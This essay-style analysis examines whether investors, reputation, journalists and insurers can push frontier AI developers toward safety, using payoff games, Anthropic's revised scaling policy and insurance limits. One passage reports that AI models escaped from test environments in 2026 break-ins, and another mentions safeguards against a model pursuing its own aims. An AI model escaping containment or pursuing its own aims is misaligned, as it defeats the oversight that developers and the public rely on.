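Some investors have a reason to care about the harm a developer does to others, even if the developer would never pay for it. A large pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so it owns part of the businesses that a reckless developer would damage. Scholars of corporate governance call such funds universal owners, and campaigners have used the same argument about climate change.

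Suppose a fund has $100 billion, of which $1 billion is in one AI developer. Skipping a safety measure would raise the developer's value by 2%, but create a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would make the developer worthless and cut the value of the fund's other holdings by 30%. The fund would gain $20 million on its stake, but its expected loss would be 0.001 × ($1 billion + $29.7 billion), or about $31 million, so it should object. A founder whose whole fortune is $1 billion of the developer's shares would also gain $20 million, but would have an expected loss of only $1 million.

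The events of September 14 support part of this argument. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% that day, partly because of oil and interest rates, while SoftBank fell 13%. A diversified investor can afford a slowdown much better than one who has invested everything in a single developer or its suppliers.

The fund's decision depends on numbers it doesn't have. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 2,000, the fund's expected loss would be about $15 million, and it should want the developer to skip the safety measure. Nobody can currently tell that probability from the one in the original example for a frontier model, least of all a fund manager reading a company's own reports. Diversified investors also share in the benefits of faster AI. In the original example, an earlier release that raised the value of the fund's other holdings by 0.02% would bring in another $20 million and also reverse its decision.

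The largest diversified investors have shown little interest in using their votes this way. Vanguard, which runs index funds and is among the biggest shareholders in all four technology companies, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals that American companies faced in the 2024 season. It said the proposals were too prescriptive or did not address a financially important risk at the company concerned. That standard leaves out harm to the rest of the portfolio, which a universal owner is supposed to care about.

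Fund managers have their own reasons not to press AI developers on safety. Their clients compare them with rival funds every quarter or year, while a catastrophe may be decades away or never happen. There is also a collective-action problem, because if an index fund spent heavily on investigating AI developers, every competing fund that owned the same shares would benefit too. Individual savers are even less able to apply pressure, because the fund usually votes on their behalf.

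### What could developers report to investors?

Better information would at least address the first of these problems. Morningstar's analyst advised readers of Anthropic's prospectus to look for serious safety incidents and for how the company tests and monitors its models. The analyst also advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models. An investor who follows this advice will treat both weak and strong safeguards as financial risks.

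Sharma proposes that boards prepare for the cost of caution. A board would state who can stop a release, what evidence would lead them to do so and who could overrule them, with the reasons recorded before the model is released. Before the board approved a launch, the finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and executives' pay. Managers who bypassed the rules would face consequences the board had already set.

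The 90-day exercise is useful because it addresses a penalty that investors already impose. A company's shares usually fall when it surprises investors by missing a sales target. If it has already told them that it keeps enough cash to wait three months, the delay is less of a shock and gives them less reason to sell. Anthropic clearly has the cash for this. Sharma also requires that the authority to delay survive an objection from the chief executive, which is harder because it would shift power away from the people who run the company.

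Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out its risks to the public. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms such as the loss of professional skills among people who rely on AI, which he says Anthropic does not mention in its 69,800 words on risk. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but he thinks Anthropic describes its efforts more than its results.

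His list of harms comes from a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Several of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection system that wrongly accused people, did not involve Anthropic's products, so the company could not report results for them. A narrower statement would be easier to check. It could list each incident in which the developer's own models harmed or endangered an outsider, with who bore the consequences and which safeguard failed.

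Chakravorti believes that such costs may eventually fall on shareholders too, and his proposal's value to investors depends on whether he is right. In the British financial cases, share prices hardly reacted to third-party harm, which gives some reason to doubt it. A public risk statement might therefore be more useful to legislators and victims' lawyers than to shareholders, unless the legislators and lawyers make the harm expensive for the company.

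## Can reputation restrain companies that are racing each other?

A sanction deters a developer only if the expected loss exceeds the gain from carelessness, and that gain depends partly on what rivals do. A company that delays a model to test it gives up more if its competitors carry on. This creates race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may otherwise get ahead. A simple game-theory model shows when damage to a company's reputation can outweigh race pressure. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is a case that the theory should be able to explain.

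### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast, without knowing the other's choice. If both are careful, each earns a profit of 50, in made-up units. If only one is fast, it takes customers from its rival and earns 70, leaving the careful company with 30. If both are fast, neither gains a lead and both have more accidents, so each earns 40.

Without a penalty, a company earns more by being fast, whatever its rival does. It earns 70 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 30 against a fast one. Both companies therefore choose to be fast and earn 40 each, although they would earn 50 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

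If critics, staff and customers can impose a loss of 25, the result depends on which companies bear it and whether anyone else gains from it.

| | No penalty | Every fast company loses 25 | A company loses 25 only if it is worse than its rival | The fast company loses 25 to its careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | 70 and 30 | 45 and 30 | 45 and 30 | 45 and 55 |
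| Both fast | 40 each | 15 each | 40 each | 40 each |

A general penalty, which hits every fast company, solves the problem. Racing against a careful rival now earns 45, less than the 50 from staying careful. Against a fast rival, being careful earns 30 and racing earns 15. Each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust its rival. With these payoffs, any general penalty above 20 would be enough.

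A relative penalty, which hits only a company that is worse than its rival, leaves two stable outcomes. Two careful companies will stay careful, because racing ahead would reduce a company's profit from 50 to 45. Two fast companies will also stay fast. Neither is penalized, because neither is worse than the other, and slowing down alone would reduce a company's profit from 40 to 30.

Which outcome the companies reach then depends on what each expects the other to do. Under the relative penalty of 25, a company should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will be careful too. A relative penalty of 60 would lower that threshold to one in five. But no relative penalty, however large, gives a company a reason to be careful if it is sure that its rival will not be.

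A ranking that compares companies only with each other can discourage one company from becoming worse than a careful group, but if every company drops the same test, their order stays the same and no company is penalized. Graders can avoid this by setting a fixed standard and failing every company that misses it. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades come close, but they penalize every company with a poor grade only if readers act on the grade itself. A customer who wants a chatbot and sees no grade above a C+ may just choose the company at the top of the list.

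Relative pressure is much stronger when the careful company gains what the fast one loses, as when a researcher or customer moves from one to the other. If the whole 25 changes hands, a company that slows down while its rival races earns 55 instead of the 40 it would earn by racing too, and being careful is again the best choice whatever the rival does. In this game, slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the careful company gains more than 10. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can restrain each other is about whether being careful attracts enough talent and business to make up for what a company loses by slowing down.

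Real companies also decide repeatedly how fast to move, so if one rushes, its rivals can rush in response. This threat encourages restraint only if companies can see what their rivals are doing and expect the race to continue. A developer that believes the next model will decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation.

### When journalists do the investigating

People can punish a company for moving fast only if someone finds out that it is doing so. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) modelled whether self-interested journalists would investigate this. They used evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy others who are doing better, so profitable strategies spread.

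The model has four populations, and each round brings together one member of each:

| Population | Choice |
|---|---|
| Users | Follow commentators' recommendations, or never adopt AI |
| Commentators (journalists and other opinion leaders) | Pay to investigate, or guess |
| Developers | Pay extra to build a safe product, or build an unsafe one |
| Regulators | Pay to enforce the rules effectively, or don't |

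A commentator who investigates a developer pays a cost c and always gets the answer right. One who guesses pays nothing but is wrong with probability q. When users follow the advice, a correct recommendation earns the commentator a reputational benefit b, and a wrong one costs w. If a share y of users follow recommendations, investigating pays better than guessing when

y × q × (b + w) > c.

Accurate reporting therefore needs a large enough audience and a serious penalty for errors. In the harder of the two settings that Balabanova and colleagues examined, an investigation reduces the payoff by 5 and a guess is wrong half the time, so b and w together must exceed 10 even if every user listens. When the rewards for accuracy and the penalties for error were too low, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

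Developers in the model earn 4 when a user adopts their product, and safety costs them 0.5. If commentators investigate, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, because users stay away. If commentators guess and regulators do nothing, a safe developer earns 1.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2. Accurate reporting can thus restrain developers without help from regulators. But regulators in the model stop investing in enforcement once commentators are restraining developers, so nobody would be doing so if the reporting later failed.

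*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes a related model with similar limits. Cooperation between developers and users did not evolve when media reports were too unreliable, or when it cost too much to follow the media or make products safe.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models play all four roles. When the reputational reward was high enough, the commentators investigated, and the developers they investigated were mostly careful. This tests how language models respond to payoffs written in a prompt, and is only weak evidence of how newsrooms behave.

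The model's assumptions make reputation more likely to work. In the model, investigations always uncover the truth, whereas outsiders who study real developers mostly see what the companies publish. Safety costs only an eighth of what a developer earns from adoption. An unsafe product harms the person who chose it, so users have a selfish reason to heed the findings, which they wouldn't have if the victims were strangers.

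Each round of the model also has only one developer, so a user who learns that its product is unsafe goes without AI. Bad publicity therefore hurts the developer regardless of how it compares with rivals. If there were a second developer, the user could switch to it even if it were only slightly better, and the penalty would depend on how the two compared. The model therefore shows how reporting might discipline a monopolist, but it doesn't cover companies that are racing each other.

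### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, contained the best-known promise to pause AI development. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety measures.

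Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new texts for the research centre GovAI:

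| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | No general promise to pause |
| Careless rivals | Strong safeguards by default, which Anthropic could lower if rivals had weaker ones | Weaker safeguards by default, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting future models from theft by governments | A requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
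| AI that does AI research | First threshold at fully automating an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, at fitting two years of AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Regular reports on overall risk, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It also promised to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

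This leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and certainly the most dangerous. In terms of the two-company game, Anthropic has promised to be careful if its rival is careful and kept the option of being fast if its rival is fast. That is a sensible response to a relative penalty, but two companies with the same policy could both stay fast indefinitely.

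Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a less familiar reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he wrote that the old promise had distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared a model past one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have greatly harmed the company. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.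 His account suggests that fear of a penalty can discourage candour even when a company has designed the penalty itself.

Events that month support his account. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks convenient, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025.

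Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not realistically meet some of the old requirements. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would pass the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect them from government-backed thieves by then without a pause or something close to it. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. If he was right, Anthropic would have faced informal sanctions for keeping its word.

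Williams and Freund agreed that the collective-action problem was real, but they worried about losing the scrutiny that came with the old promise. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have been an obvious breach and would have drawn intense scrutiny. A report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to cause the same outcry. They also faulted Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Still, they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

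Others were less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

### What did the change cost Anthropic?

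Dropping the promise did Anthropic little visible harm. Private investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, adds that SaferAI had already cut Anthropic's risk-management rating from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, with no apparent effect on its valuation. The Future of Life Institute's overall score for Anthropic also barely changed.

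Rapid growth could have hidden a modest financial penalty, and Anthropic did lose some trust. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But some of these critics objected mainly that Anthropic was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors, so the February revision explains at most part of the criticism.

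Anthropic still halted some of its training that August, although the revised framework no longer contained a general promise to do so. In April the company had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But without the general promise, outsiders could no longer accuse it of breaking its word if it carried on training.

### Escape clauses at other companies

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all tied their precautions to other companies' behaviour. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April to let it weaken its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change publicly. Google DeepMind had revised its own framework in February, presenting its safeguards as recommendations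 for the whole industry and noting that they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, took rivals' models into account. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, but it counted only dangers that the model would "uniquely enable". If a rival's model already offered criminals the same help, the danger from Meta's model would not count.

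These companies cannot have been following Anthropic's 2026 decision, but they may have borrowed from its earlier escape clause. Williams and Freund report that the clause covered only extreme emergencies in 2023, but that the second version, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The companies may also have had a common source, since METR, working with Karnofsky, had advised developers in 2023 to leave themselves room to continue if others raced ahead.

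A company can also keep a commitment's wording but dispute its meaning. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases recorded by the Midas Project, which tracks such policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking ability. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure.

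Google released an improved version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think system the same month. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those for Gemini 3 Pro and said it had done additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. In both cases, the public was using the model before any outsider could determine whether the company had followed its rules.

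### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted much of this in July 2024. As Gallagher recounts, they argued that companies would easily discard safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Only large investors and suppliers of computing power can cover the cost of training frontier models, they reasoned, and these backers want a return and will not tolerate safety commitments that get in its way. A company that starts out caring about safety must therefore act like a profit-maximiser to keep its funding, or fall behind companies that do.

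Anthropic's contracts would make a pause harder to afford. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists commitments to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's computing services and chips, and $30 billion on Microsoft's. A company that paused would still owe this money but would earn less to pay it with. Karnofsky, one of the people who write the frameworks, accepts part of the argument. He does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's.

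Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push others to adopt it. He asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

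This is the case in the two-company game where the careful company gains what the fast one loses. Amodei's account is plausible because developers compete fiercely for researchers. But he has an obvious interest in the theory, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them.

The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on the idea. Admiration for Anthropic cannot fully explain this spread, because many of the companies had promised governments at the Seoul summit to write a framework.

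Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now has the more modest expectation that a few companies with committed staff will do good work under such policies, and that the rest will match the visible parts of that work. He thinks public goals can motivate those staff even without the threat of a pause, because missing a goal embarrasses the company and annoys its leaders.

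There is some evidence that reputation can restrain companies that are racing each other. In February 2026 Anthropic set a non-binding goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it did not require the company to hold back a model.

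Visibility mattered again in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the model's documentation mentioned a hidden safeguard that would worsen its answers to anyone who appeared to be using it to build a rival frontier model. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible to users, but kept the restriction. Critics could force this change because Anthropic had written the safeguard down. If it had quietly shortened a test instead, they would have had nothing to quote.

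Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and, on November 30, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, neither of which it would have done if Hermle and Leicht were entirely right. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

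The share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the stock had traded for less than two weeks and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated all weekend. But the delay did not trigger a sell-off. Hermle and Leicht could reply that a reputation for safety is valuable to Anthropic, so a short delay may help it commercially. That reply makes their theory hard to refute, since almost any sacrifice might eventually benefit the company. A long pause that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier would be a counterexample, but no leading developer has tried one.

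Companies appear to copy safety measures that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing a framework. They have been much less willing to copy, or even keep, measures that could make them lose their position. Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that wants its rivals to keep following its example therefore has to keep racing them.

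Amodei's latest proposal gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic will go alone. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Until others have to do the same, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

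## Can informal sanctions prevent rare catastrophes?

Waiting 14 days before using a new model means Anthropic gives up some immediate benefit to guard against a disaster that will probably not happen in any given year. Informal sanctions do little to encourage such precautions, even when the disaster would be enormous.

### A company can lose only what it is worth

Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, and its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, about 40% of a year's world output. A $5 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The figures for the risk, harm and safeguard are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

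| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $50 trillion | At most $1.75 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.1% of that) | $50 billion | At most $1.75 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result of buying it | Gain of $45 billion | Loss of at least $3.25 billion |

To society, the safeguard is worth ten times its price, but the company does better without it, even if the company knows that the disaster would destroy it. Angrier critics or better-organized customers would not change this, because they cannot take more than everything the company has. The company would have a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if the chance of disaster exceeded about 0.29%, at which point society's expected loss would be more than $140 billion.

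Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot compensate its victims in full. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence from environmental law that such companies take less care. Small developers have the least to lose. A start-up worth $10 billion that released the same model would have at most $10 million at stake.

Fear of bankruptcy does not always make a company careful either. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which companies take extra care if an accident is the main threat to their survival. If poor sales are the main threat, they take even less care than their limited assets would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups worry most about falling behind.

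The $1.75 billion is also a maximum. Most of the victims would be strangers to the company, and in the studies of banks and polluters, investors hardly reacted to harm of that kind beyond the legal costs. If the disaster cost the company only a tenth of its value, its expected loss would be $175 million.

A catastrophe would attract far more attention than a money-laundering fine, so customers and investors would probably react more strongly than they did in those studies. But they would have to know whom to blame. If an attacker used three companies' models over several months to design a virus, investigators might never establish which company's model had mattered. For the same reason, Trout expects that developers would be unlikely to face liability for some harms caused by many interacting AI agents. The government might also rescue a developer it considered vital to the economy or national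 security, although a public backlash would make this less likely.

### Careful or lucky?

Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. Their chances of going ten years without a catastrophe are 99% and 90%, respectively. An observer who initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless should, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is careful at 52%. Reaching 90% would take more than 240 years without one, and the company would have to keep the same habits and sell much the same product throughout.

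Customers, investors and recruits therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record, and managers learn just as little from it about their own work. A manager who raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1% and left after five years would have a 95% chance of leaving before anything went wrong. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that managers stay in their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so it is hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

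Competition may even favor developers who misjudge the risk because, as Trout points out, the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies that underestimate a common problem, such as chatbots inventing facts, soon hear about it from customers and can correct themselves, but they get no such feedback about rare disasters.

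Punishment after a catastrophe cannot undo the harm. The employers in Johnson's study improved after reading about another employer's fine, but companies can learn this way only if the first accident is small enough for everyone to recover from. To prevent a catastrophe, the penalty has to work as a threat that the company takes seriously. Psychologists have found that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. A manager who treats the chance of a catastrophe this way expects no punishment, however severe it would be.

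### Founders and staff would suffer too

One reply is that the people running a developer have more to lose than its market value, because they and their families would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. Many of these leaders take that possibility seriously. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Even the risk of their own death may not give founders enough selfish reason to pay for a safeguard. Suppose that the disaster in the example would kill everyone at the company, including a founder who owns 2% of it. The founder's share of the $5 billion safeguard is $100 million, and the safeguard reduces the expected loss on the founder's shares by $35 million. The founder would therefore pay a net $65 million to avoid a 0.1% chance of death, which is worthwhile on purely selfish grounds only if they value their own life at $65 billion or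 more. Employees with few shares would bear much less of the cost and face the same risk of death, so they have a stronger personal reason than founders to insist on the safeguard.

Most founders presumably care about other people too, but this can lead them to either slow down or speed up. Trout argues that leaders of AI companies seem to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. Someone who believes this and trusts their own company more than its rivals may think going faster is responsible. Amodei runs a frontier developer despite his own estimate of the danger.

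Good intentions can also fail when several companies decide separately. If ten well-meaning developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the developer who most underestimates the danger can expose everyone to it.

Their personal stake probably makes founders and staff more careful about disasters that could kill everyone, including them. It gives them much less reason to prevent smaller catastrophes that they could expect to survive comfortably, such as an attack on another country's power grid.

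### What near misses can teach

A near miss, an incident that does limited damage but reveals how a much worse one could happen, gives people something to react to before a catastrophe. If near misses are much more common than disasters, they also help outsiders tell whether a developer is careful or just lucky. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of a near miss each year and a careless one has a 50% chance. After five years without a near miss, an observer who initially thought the developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should be about 96% sure that it is careful. If there were no near misses to look for, reaching that confidence would take centuries.

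The calculation assumes that outsiders learn of every near miss. If the careful company reports all of its near misses and the careless one reports a tenth, each has a 5% chance of reporting one in a given year, so outsiders can't tell from the reports which company is careful. A company that monitors its models well will also find more near misses than one that hardly looks. Audiences that punish every report will often punish the wrong company. They would do better to judge how quickly a company noticed the problem, whether it told the people affected and whether the same failure happened again.

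After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and repaired their test environments, which shows that near misses can change developers' conduct. But OpenAI could hardly have hidden the most embarrassing incident, because the victim had already reported it. The repairs also dealt mainly with models escaping from tests, and would do little to stop someone from using a released model to design a virus. A failed attempt to build a biological weapon might leave no trace for anyone to learn from.

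Companies can also ignore the near misses they know about. Trout cites research on why BP ignored close calls at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a study of nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The study found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures appeared to be in order. Because every near miss ends without a catastrophe, a manager who wants to continue can present it as proof that the safeguards worked.

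### When one accident hurts every company

A catastrophe at one developer would also badly hurt its rivals, so they have a reason to prevent it. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. AI companies know they could face something similar. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even if its own models caused no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

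If the disaster would instead wipe out an entire industry worth $10 trillion, the industry's expected loss would be $10 billion, twice the cost of the safeguard, so the companies would gain by paying for it together. They would have to agree on who pays and let competitors check that the safeguard works, without breaking competition law. The leading developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO, the nuclear operators' institute.

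US nuclear operators did not organize themselves until after an accident. In 1975 Congress required them to share the cost of large accidents, but each would pay only after one happened. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. That accident was serious but caused no immediate deaths, so for the industry it was a near miss. The AI industry's first major accident may not be as mild.

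A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide each other's failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity, pressured the two companies to settle abruptly. The settlement kept the public from learning more about the accident.

### Could insurers make developers pay in advance?

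An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster charges a yearly premium beforehand, and can lower it for a company that adopts a safeguard. It can also inspect the company, require precautions or refuse to cover it. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits directly from any further reduction in risk. Insurers could therefore press for safety in years when nothing goes wrong and nobody else is paying attention.

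An insured company may take less care because someone else will pay. Trout finds that insurers' efforts are most likely to outweigh this effect for large accidents that harm third parties. Studies of oil spills and leaking storage tanks, for example, suggest that insurance reduced the harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems, but says the company did not fund the research.

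Trout had expected the main problem to be that developers could not pay for the damage they caused. He considered whether they could pay a bill of about $20 billion, which appears to be the most any one company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups could not. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably have had to raise more money. Anthropic, then worth roughly $60 billion, could now pay the bill from cash.

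This finding is compatible with the limit on what a company can lose, because $20 billion is a tiny part of the $50 trillion in the example, and no developer could pay for a disaster of that size. The finding does show that the largest developers could pay for accidents costing tens of billions of dollars if a court held them responsible. For these companies, Trout puts more weight on competition, overconfidence and the temptation to let others pay for safety research. Trout expects that Altman and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

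Insurance cannot fix the incentive in the example through its price alone. The premium for a 0.1% chance of a $20 billion payout is $20 million, so an insurer could discount no more than that for a safeguard that costs $5 billion. Insurers would have to influence developers mainly through inspections and conditions on coverage. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, keeps nuclear engineers on its staff and sets premiums partly according to what they find. It was already insuring operators when Three Mile Island melted down, though nobody knows how many accidents it had prevented.

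### Is there enough insurance?

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Trout's figures suggest that this warning was realistic. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus to absorb losses of every kind, which is about 2% of the harm in the example.

Insurers offer much less than that in practice. Semafor reported that OpenAI had cover for emerging AI risks of perhaps $300 million, although sources disagreed about the amount. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Offshore oil companies have faced similar limits. Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist, told Congress that they could typically buy about $1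 billion of liability cover and that insurers could not provide $10 billion (*Hartwig speaks to congressional panel*, ProgramBusiness).

Insurers also dislike losses that happen at the same time. They can cover house fires cheaply because a fire in one city seldom causes one in another, but a single flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) warns that insurers respond to risks like this by either withdrawing or charging prohibitive prices. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from nuclear or radiological harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the AI disasters people fear most.

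An insurer may also find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than harm. Trout cites research showing that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help companies keep damaging information hidden. An AI insurer that did the same would weaken informal sanctions, because customers and journalists would learn less about each incident.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with dangers that nobody has thought of. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared, but they became much better at managing these risks once they had recognized them.

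One way to learn before a disaster happens is to study hypothetical ones. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a US government terrorism-insurance programme that gives insurers detailed scenarios, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta or a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing services. The insurers estimate the total losses from each. The essay proposes a similar exercise for AI.

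A scenario exercise would help most with estimating the size of the harm. An insurer can count the hospitals and banks that depend on a cloud service, but it has no comparable way to estimate how likely a model is to attack one. In the example, the safeguard is well worth its cost to society if the chance of disaster is 0.1%, but not if it is 0.001%. The exercise could not show which figure is right, though it could identify precautions worth taking at either probability, such as a cheap backup system for hospitals.

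Catastrophe bonds might provide an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Investors who buy one lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI losses too large for insurers. If investors demanded 3% extra interest to cover one developer and 1% to cover another, customers and recruits could see which one investors considered riskier before anyone was hurt. But investors would know little more about the developers' safeguards than other outsiders do, so the bonds would need to come with inspections. Neither bonds nor insurance could usefully price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payout.

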